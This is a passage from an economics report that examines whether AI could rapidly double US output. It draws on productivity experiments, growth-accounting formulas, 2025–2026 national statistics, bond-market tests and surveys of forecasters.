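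The true gain was probably larger, because developers had come to depend on AI too much for a fair test. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR did not allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the most enthusiastic AI users.

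METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR assigned each either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot, and the task suits AI well because a computer can measure success.

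Speeding up one task also doesn't necessarily raise a firm's output by as much. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than the firms' software output. With AI agents, checking the code became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

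### Hulten's theorem

To get from a task to the whole economy, economists use a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a country spends $100 a year on everything it produces, and $5 of that pays for answering customers' emails. If AI cuts the cost of answering them by 20%, the country saves $1, and the same people and machines can produce about 1% more. In general:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving

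For small changes, the theorem holds no matter how closely the tasks depend on one another, because in a competitive market each task's price already reflects how much output depends on it.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies the formula. It estimates that AI could do or help with tasks that make up 20% of GDP, and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of GDP. It also estimates that AI will cut labour costs on these tasks by 27%. Labour accounts for 53.5% of their cost, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the ten-year gain to below 0.53%, because some tasks depend so much on context that they will be hard for AI to learn.

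Aghion and Bunel, in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with their own reading of the research and get about ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
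| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Nearly half of the gap, measured in logarithms, comes from disagreement about how much of the economy AI could affect. Another third comes from disagreement about how much of that work is worth automating. Only about a sixth comes from the saving per task, which the experiments measure, so more experiments would do little to resolve the disagreement.

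The inputs also rest on thin evidence. Acemoglu's 27% averages two early experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support. His 23% comes from a 2024 study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which has different costs for firms than a chatbot does. According to Cunningham, the IMF's forecast for Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast for the United States use the same 23%. Their low results therefore support Acemoglu's less than they seem to.

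Aghion and Bunel's inputs are also uncertain. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel write that plausible values for these inputs give anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The bottom of that range matches Acemoglu's forecast.

The OECD's researchers start from a cost saving of 30% and add two effects that the simple formula leaves out. Cheaper output in one industry lowers costs in the industries that buy from it, which raises the total gain. Spending also moves towards industries that AI improves less, which reduces the gain and is known as the Baumol effect. With both included, they estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States. In a 2025 extension to the G7 countries, which Cunningham also summarises, the researchers expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the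 United States and Britain. Gains in several of the other countries are up to 50% smaller, because they have fewer jobs in fields such as finance and may adopt AI more slowly.

### Estimates from people's use of AI

AI companies can see which tasks people bring to their systems. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated how long a person would need for the tasks in 100,000 conversations, with and without its help. It estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI and about 80% less time with it.

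According to PYMNTS in *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*, Anthropic matched these tasks to occupations and weighted each occupation by its total wages. Anthropic estimated an extra 1.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year for a decade, or 1.8 points of growth in output per worker. *AI Economics* (2026) attributes the difference between this estimate and Acemoglu's forecast mainly to the gain per task.

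Several things could make Anthropic's estimate too high. Claude judged its own usefulness, and the developers in METR's study badly misjudged how much AI helped them. People also bring Claude the tasks it does well, and the conversations don't include the time they later spend checking its answers. Extra TFP growth of 1.1 percentage points a year for ten years implies that AI would save about 17% of all paid work time, but American workers surveyed by Bick et al. reported saving 2.3%.

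In January 2026 Anthropic adjusted the estimate for tasks that Claude fails, which cut it by about half, according to The Decoder. When other firms' software sent requests automatically, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. People chatting with Claude did better on long tasks because they could correct it. Practice may raise success rates further. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and got successful answers more often.

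### What doubling in five years would take

We can also use the formula to work out what a given growth rate requires. Output doubles in five years if it grows by 15% a year. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would raise it by 10% in that time, so AI would have to make it 81% larger than it would otherwise be. If firms added equipment in step with output, AI would need to raise TFP by about 43%, since 1.81 to the power of 0.6 (labour's share of income) is 1.43. Dividing 43% by 0.6 gives 71%, so the share of paid work that AI affects, multiplied by the average saving on that work, would have to equal 71%.

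| Average saving in labour costs | Share of all paid work that AI must affect within five years |
|---|---|
| 27% (Acemoglu) | 264%, which is impossible |
| 40% (Aghion and Bunel) | 178%, which is impossible |
| 80% (Anthropic's estimate of time saved) | 89% |
| 100% (the work becomes free) | 71% |

In Acemoglu's forecast, the product of these two numbers is about 1.2% after ten years, and in Aghion and Bunel's it is 12%. If savings per task stay near those in most of the experiments, output cannot double in five years even if AI helps with every job in the economy, because doubling would require AI to do most work almost for free.

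### Why the formula fails for large changes

These requirements are approximate because Hulten's theorem is exact only for tiny changes. Forecasters can write the cost saving as a percentage, as Acemoglu does, or as a logarithm, as Korinek and his colleagues do in their three scenarios for 2030. The two methods agree for small savings but give very different answers for large ones. The table assumes that AI makes half of all work cheaper, that all income goes to workers, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks in the full model is 0.5.

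| Fall in the cost of half of all work | Formula with percentages | Formula with logarithms | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5% | +5% | +5% |
| 50% | +25% | +41% | +37% |
| 90% | +45% | +216% | +131% |
| 100% | +50% | infinite | +300% |

The percentage version counts savings only on the work people do now, although firms would use far more of any task that became cheap. The logarithmic version assumes that a task keeps its share of spending no matter how cheap it gets. At an elasticity of 0.5, the Baumol effect shrinks that share, so further savings matter less. The difference is small in the scenarios for 2030. The MIT Stone Center calculates a TFP gain of 14.4% from the formula in the extreme scenario, compared with 13.4% in the economists' simulation.

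For the economy to double within five years in the full model, about 26% of paid work would have to become free, assuming the workers released from it do other jobs equally well and firms have enough equipment. If those workers produced nothing elsewhere, the share would be 45%. Both figures are well below the formula's 71% but far above the estimated 1.4% of paid work that AI took part in by mid-2026, and that work was cheaper but not free.

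### What the formula leaves out

The formula multiplies savings by each task's present share of GDP, so it assigns no value to work that nobody does yet. If AI made a new kind of medical treatment possible, the formula would leave out its value. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same approach, and its forecast also excludes new products and improvements in quality.

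GDP leaves out unpaid work at home. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses web browsing data to estimate that ChatGPT made people 76-176% more efficient at productive, non-leisure online tasks. That range depends heavily on assumptions about how people divide their time, but even a much smaller gain would benefit households without raising GDP.

Faster research is a more important omission for forecasts of rapid growth. Aghion and his co-authors call their median of 0.68 points a lower bound because it excludes AI's help in producing ideas. The best evidence of this help comes from AI companies themselves. After 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in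 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this estimate. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from the code that Anthropic's staff produce, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021-2024. If the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Doubling one company's research speed adds little to GDP until the better models change work elsewhere.

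The formula also treats AI's abilities as fixed at the time of the experiment. Merali found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for a task by a further 8%. Projecting that trend, he forecasts a 20% rise in US productivity over a decade, about 30 times Acemoglu's figure. He multiplies a 175% productivity gain on affected tasks by the 20% of work that Acemoglu counts as exposed and a labour share of 57%, with no deduction for tasks that are not worth automating. A worker who is 175% more productive needs 64% less time for the same work, and using that time saving in the formula instead gives about 7%.

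People may also limit the gains from better models. In Merali's experiment, larger models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not hand in better work than people using smaller ones. They seem to have stopped improving the work once it was good enough. An AI system that does a whole task by itself would avoid this limit, and experiments on people using chatbots provide little evidence about such systems.

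### Which inputs are out of date

AI has changed greatly since the experiments behind Acemoglu's forecast. In March 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, measured on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. This task length is now doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

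This makes the 27% saving too low an estimate for software. The 19% slowdown in METR's first trial is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the developers in it used models from early 2025. Forecasters should raise their estimate of the share of computer work that AI could affect, because Acemoglu's 20% is based on 2023 judgements about chatbots that could not do a day's work by themselves.

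Acemoglu's discount for tasks that are hard to learn has held up better. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Ordinary work may be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can complete with measurements from inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

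The share of work that firms actually give to AI is also not clearly ahead of Acemoglu's forecast. He expected 4.6% after ten years. The estimate for mid-2026 is 1.4%, or about 30% of that figure after a little over a fifth of the time. At a steady pace, the share would reach roughly 6% by 2034, though few people expect the pace to stay steady.

If newer AI justified doubling Acemoglu's estimates of the share of tasks exposed to AI (to 40%), the share of those that are profitable to automate (to 46%) and the labor cost saving on them (to 54%), the TFP gain would be eight times as large, or 5.3% over ten years. That would still add only about half a percentage point a year to TFP growth.

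## What economic statistics show so far

Growth of 10% a year would be obvious in national statistics, but an extra half a percentage point a year would be hard to see, because statistical agencies often revise a single quarter's growth by more than that. The American economy grew by about 2.3% in the four quarters to September 2026, which is close to its usual pace. Productivity has grown faster since 2023 than it did from 2005 to 2022, but economists disagree about how much AI has contributed.

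### GDP in 2025 and 2026

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth a full year would bring at the quarter's pace, so output rose by a little over 1% in those three months. Adding up everyone's income instead of everything produced gave almost the same rate, 4.4%.

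BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter as more data come in. Every autumn it also revises about five years of figures (BEA, 2026). The table shows how its estimates changed. The latest figure for 2025 comes from *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), and the rest come from BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026).

| Quarter | First estimate | Second | Third | Latest |
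|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| January–March 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | – | 4.3% |

Some of the swings in growth have nothing to do with AI. Government spending fell at the end of 2025, for example, when the federal government shut down for several weeks. Quartz reported, before the autumn revision, that growth was 2.1% in 2025, down from 2.8% in 2024. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running forecast of 2.9% growth for the last quarter of 2026. Output would double in about 16 years if growth stayed at 4.3%, and in about 30 years at the 2.3% average of the latest four quarters.

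Gross output, a measure of total sales, rose at a rate of 5.0% in the second quarter of 2026, while GDP rose at 2.2%, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The gap was widest in private services, where gross output rose by 6.0% and value added by 2.5%. AI fees may explain part of the gap, because gross output can count the same fee more than once. Measuring growth by total sales would make the economy appear to grow more than twice as fast as it did.

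### Productivity

Output per hour worked in American business, excluding farms, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had first estimated the rate at 3.6%. Over a full year, output per hour rose 2.4%, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947.

The trend is a better guide than one quarter. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), from the San Francisco Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that business output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% a year during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004. The increase of one percentage point from the 2005–2022 rate is smaller than the 1.3-point revision to the third quarter of 2026.

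Revisions can also change the trend. In March 2026, BLS (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 but left output unchanged. This raised estimated productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) found a similar revival in manufacturing after the first quarter of 2026. By December, BLS's revised figures put manufacturing output per hour 0.1% below its level a year earlier.

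Total factor productivity (TFP) looks weaker. BLS estimates that it grew by 0.8% in 2025, after 1.5% in 2024, according to Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running* (2026). The San Francisco Fed also publishes a quarterly version that allows for how hard firms use their workers and machines. A factory that runs its machines for an extra shift gets more output from the same equipment without any better technology, so the bank's economists subtract their estimate of such changes. The quarterly figures in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) divide the growth of output per hour over the four quarters to June 2026 as follows:

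| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More equipment per hour worked, and more skilled workers | 0.9 |
| Harder use of workers and equipment | 1.5 |
| Better technology (TFP after the adjustment) | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 |

American firms probably did not get worse at producing things. The adjusted series is very noisy, with growth of 2.4% in one of those quarters and −2.2% in another, partly because economists can only estimate how hard people and machines are working. The table also predates the autumn revisions, which raised GDP growth in early 2026 and lowered it in late 2025. Investment in reorganising work around AI may also hold down measured TFP for a while, as the productivity J-curve implies. Still, no figure in the table is close to the 6% annual TFP growth that 10% economic growth would need.

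### How much growth comes from building data centres

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because firms spend heavily on data centres and chips. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, in which business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4% and software at 9.6%. The figure for all business investment has since been revised to 16.1%. Business investment is about a seventh of GDP, so growth at the revised rate accounts for a little over two percentage points of GDP growth before allowing for imports.

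Many of the chips and finished servers for data centres come from Asia, so buying them adds less to American GDP than the amount spent. If a company pays $100 for a server, of which $80 went to factories in Asia, investment rises by $100, BEA subtracts $80 of imports, and GDP rises by only $20. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a report in the Chinese financial press, estimates that imports of all kinds took about 2.6 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter.

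Published estimates of AI's contribution to growth differ widely, depending on whether they subtract imported equipment. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year. His figure did not subtract imports. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, later said that AI investment had added practically nothing to American growth in 2025 because so much of the equipment came from abroad. Subtracting imports, as Hatzius did, is the better way to judge how much extra the United States itself produced.

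Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI investment were 2% of GDP and grew by 40% in a year, it would add 0.8 points to growth before subtracting imports. If it then stayed at the new level, it would add nothing the next year, and if it fell back, it would subtract 0.8 points. Some of the spending reduces other activity. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, which Rainey attributes to data centres displacing home building. Any lasting gain has to come from the work that data centres do once they are running.

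### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms in the four countries had adopted AI, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study. That is far above the 18% of American firms in official surveys, which long asked a narrower question.

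Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the productivity gain would then come from employing fewer people. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Even if the executives are right, AI would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

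Many firms that reported "no impact" in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues may have had small gains, since a firm where AI saved 1% of working time might not notice. The paper came out in February 2026, before that year's best AI agents. Averages may also hide large differences. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found substantial variation among the nearly 750 corporate executives surveyed. Managers increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). This is weaker evidence than a survey because managers have a reason to present their companies as good at using AI.

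### Whether AI explains the productivity pickup

Some evidence that AI is raising productivity comes from the information sector, which includes software publishers and data processing, where AI should help first. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per hour there has risen unusually fast since generative AI arrived, well ahead of the national rate. But the sector produces only about 5% of GDP, so even five extra percentage points of growth there would add only about a quarter of a point to GDP growth.

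They can also point to workers' reports of time savings, which imply that AI could have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth since late 2022. That would be most of the one-point increase in growth, though workers may misjudge how much time they save.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reach a different conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judge that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far and that the pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The timing supports their view, because output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

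Korinek and his colleagues estimate that AI took part in about 1.4% of paid work by mid-2026, which also points to a small effect. If AI made people 35-57% more productive at that work, it has raised TFP by about 0.3-0.4% in total, or roughly 0.1 points a year. Even counting the extra equipment firms would buy in response, this explains less than a fifth of the pickup. An effect this small also fits the weak TFP figures better than the 0.7 points do.

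These statistics don't rule out a boom that is just beginning. Fortune (2026) quotes Federal Reserve researchers who say the start of a long period of high growth "is usually only obvious with the benefit of some hindsight".

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, asked which statistics should change first if the economy were approaching explosive growth. His model assumes that computers and software improve steadily and can replace labour fairly easily. In a typical simulation, described in *Failed Singularity Model* on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10% more effective each year.

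Growth in this model speeds up even though technology does not. Because the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a larger share of their money on capital as it becomes cheaper to use. When capital earns 40% of income, a 10% improvement in capital adds about 4 points to growth. When it earns 60%, the same improvement adds about 6 points, and the effect keeps growing as capital's share approaches 100%. If the elasticity were below 1, capital's share would shrink as capital became cheaper, and so would its contribution to growth, as the Baumol effect predicts.

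The American data contradicted four of the model's six predictions. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes most of the results from an earlier version of the paper. The last column uses the BLS, San Francisco Fed and investment figures above, along with Carollo and colleagues' findings on prices.

| Prediction | Nordhaus's result | American data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
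| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Faster than in 2005–2022, slower than in 1996–2004 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Workers' share of business output is 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Slightly: 3.0% against 2.4% in the year to June |
| Investment goods get cheaper relative to wages, faster and faster | No | Memory chips and some other inputs to data centres have become more expensive |
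| Computers and software become a larger part of all capital | Yes | Probably, given how fast investment in them is growing |
| Wage growth speeds up | No | Hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year after inflation |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his conclusion as no singularity before 2100. More of the indicators are now moving in the direction the model predicts, but the changes are small. If capital kept growing 0.6 percentage points a year faster than output, the ratio of capital to output would take more than a century to double.

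The most striking change is the fall in workers' share of income to a record low, but this could have several causes. The share was already falling in the 2000s, well before generative AI. Profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7% in the year to September 2026, but companies can increase profits by raising prices, without replacing any workers. If machines were starting to build machines, capital's share of income should rise most in the industries that make equipment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab had found no such rise in electronics by July 2026.

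Nordhaus's tests can also miss an early take-off, because a small automated sector could grow very fast and hardly change national totals. Figures for single industries may show this growth earlier. Interest rates might move sooner still, because investors act on what they expect.

### Signs that rapid doubling has begun

The following changes would be evidence of a take-off, in roughly the order in which they might appear:

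- **AI research speeds up without a matching rise in chips and staff.** This is what theories of self-improving research predict when returns to research are above 1. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, AI's help to researchers has so far been at most about 60% of what this would take. Such a change could still leave GDP unaffected.
- **Firms give AI more than twice as much work every year.** In models where AI takes over tasks one by one, growth depends on the share of work it does. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario needs that share to rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 3% in mid-2027, 8% in 2028 and 19% in 2029.
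- **Spending on AI grows as a share of GDP even as the price of AI work falls.** That would mean AI was replacing other inputs or taking over new tasks fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect. If the share shrank as prices fell, AI would be following the path of clothing.
- **Productivity rises quickly in health care, construction and other slow industries.** The theory of weak links predicts modest growth until this happens, as in the 1920s, when rapid progress in American factories did little for farms, shops and offices.
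- **TFP growth stays above 3% for several years after the adjustment for harder use of workers and machines.** Standard growth accounting implies that this would support growth of about 5% a year while workers earn 60% of income.
- **Workers' share of income falls by several points a year while output accelerates.** Models in which machines replace labour predict both together, and in the extreme scenario the share falls by about four points a year. A falling share with ordinary growth could simply reflect higher profits.
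- **The capital stock grows by 10% a year or more, up from about 3% now.** In an economy where machines do all the work, output grows only as fast as the stock of machines, so lasting growth of 10% or more is impossible without this.
- **Electricity, machine tools and robots double within a few years.** In Binder's model of self-reproducing industry, the first doubling after full automation means growth of 15-19% a year in the output of power and other utilities. Owners of capital would also receive nearly all the money spent on electronics and machinery.

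## What investors, forecasters and bettors expect

National statistics can show a take-off only after it has started. Interest rates could rise before then, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Surveys and bets also record expectations, sometimes as a probability of rapid growth. Most forecasters expect the American economy to grow by 2-4% a year over the next several years, but a small group sees a serious chance of double-digit growth.

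### The interest-rate test

Economists connect interest rates to growth through the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + θ × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, meaning interest minus inflation, and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. ρ (rho) is time preference, or how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait. θ (theta) is aversion to uneven consumption. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much once people are twice as rich, and if θ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

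With time preference of 1% a year, the rule gives these real interest rates:

| θ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 15% | Growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 8.5% | 16% |
| 1 | 3% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 31% | 61% |

Growth of 15% a year would make people about eight times as rich in 15 years. Anyone who expected that would want to borrow now and repay out of a much larger income, or at least stop saving. Interest rates would therefore rise until enough people agreed to lend. Korinek and Suh used this link between growth and interest rates in reverse to calculate growth of 18% from the return on capital.

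In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used the rule to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. They considered two outcomes, world growth above 30% a year and human extinction. The prospect of extinction also raises interest rates, because people save less for a future they may not live to see. The yearly risk of extinction adds to time preference in the rule, so a 3% risk would raise the real rate by about three percentage points.

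Long-term real rates should therefore be very high if investors expect either outcome soon, but they have been low. The US government's ten-year inflation-linked bond, whose payments rise with consumer prices, yielded about 1% to 2.5% from 2023 to 2025. By this test, investors did not expect transformative AI within ten years.

The argument works only if interest rates respond to expected growth in practice. Chow and colleagues found that when real rates were higher in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth over the next 10 to 20 years also tended to be higher. In surveys covering 89 countries, real rates rose when professional forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts. But the study's American inflation-linked data run only from 1999 to 2022, which covers just two separate decades. All of the evidence also comes from ordinary growth rates, so it cannot confirm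 that the relationship would hold at 15% growth.

The test is also much better at detecting that investors are sure of a boom than that they give it a modest chance. Suppose investors expect growth of 2% for five years, then either 2% or 15% for the next five, and θ is 1. If they are sure of the boom, a ten-year bond should yield 9.4%. If they give it a 20% chance, the bond should yield 4.0%, compared with 3.0% if they rule it out. The effect is small because people save mainly for the futures in which they stay relatively poor. A difference of one percentage point would be hard to notice, since the ten-year real yield rose by more than three points between 2021 and 2023, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation. Bond prices are therefore strong evidence that investors don't generally believe a boom is coming, but they are consistent with investors giving it a 10% or 20% chance.

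### Why bond markets might miss it

One reply is that few investors believe in explosive growth, and those who do own too little to move the price of government bonds. They could profit by borrowing for the long term at today's rates, but they might lose money for years before other investors agreed with them. Chow and colleagues note that it doesn't matter if ordinary households fail to foresee the boom, as long as investors in financial markets do, so the reply holds only if professional investors are wrong.

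Investors are sometimes wrong. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading in several countries, and then fell by a third in less than five weeks. But investors corrected that mistake quickly, and they have had years to consider predictions of transformative AI.

The Ramsey rule also has exceptions. Chow and colleagues cite work by Trammell showing that if new goods keep appearing, an extra dollar can stay valuable however rich people become, which gives them a reason to save. The same is true if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, because growth that raises everyone's consumption equally leaves them no more satisfied. In both cases explosive growth would not raise interest rates, although the prospect of extinction still would.

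Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. An office worker who thinks AI might make everyone rich or might take her job has a reason to save more. In the standard formula, uncertainty subtracts θ² × (variance of growth) / 2 from the interest rate. If θ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, the rate falls by two points. Bringing the 31% in the table down to 5% would take a standard deviation of about 36 points, so uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain why rates are so low.

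A later study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields, including those on inflation-linked bonds, fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or became less worried about extreme outcomes. The sample is small, and many other things move bond yields over several weeks. A fall also shows only how a release compared with what investors had expected, so it does not reveal how much growth they expected before the release.

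Borrowing costs in late 2026 are higher than they were for most of the 2010s, but far below what the rule implies for a boom. 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese report on Wall Street's year-end forecasts, puts mortgage rates at almost 7% and forecasts core inflation of 2.4-2.7% in late 2027. Subtracting inflation gives a real mortgage rate of about 4.5%, which is well above the government's real borrowing cost because mortgage lenders also charge for their expenses and for the risk that borrowers repay early. Even if 4.5% were the safe real rate, a θ of 1 would imply growth of only 3.5%, and lenders who expected growth of 15% would not offer 30-year loans at 7%.

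A rise in yields would not prove investors expected a boom either. The largest data-centre companies plan to invest about $500 billion more than in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), and borrowing on that scale can push up interest rates by itself. Most economists also expect the Federal Reserve to raise short-term rates two or three more times within four months to reduce inflation.

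Share prices are a worse guide than bonds to how much growth investors expect. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to convert those profits into a price today. If θ is 2, each extra point of growth raises that rate by two points, so the prospect of a boom could lower share prices. High prices for AI companies show that investors expect those companies to earn a lot, but the companies could do so by taking business from other firms, without making the whole economy grow much faster.

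### What economists and AI experts forecast

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. It covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

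Respondents first forecast American growth given everything they believed about AI. They then forecast it for three scenarios that describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive.
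- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth under rapid progress, 2025–29 | Growth under rapid progress, 2045–49 |
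|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even if it happened, the economy would take 20 years to double under their median forecast, compared with 28 years at 2.5% growth. No group, including the one with staff from AI companies, had a median growth forecast near 10%. Under rapid progress, economists gave a 10% chance that annual growth in the late 2040s would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%.

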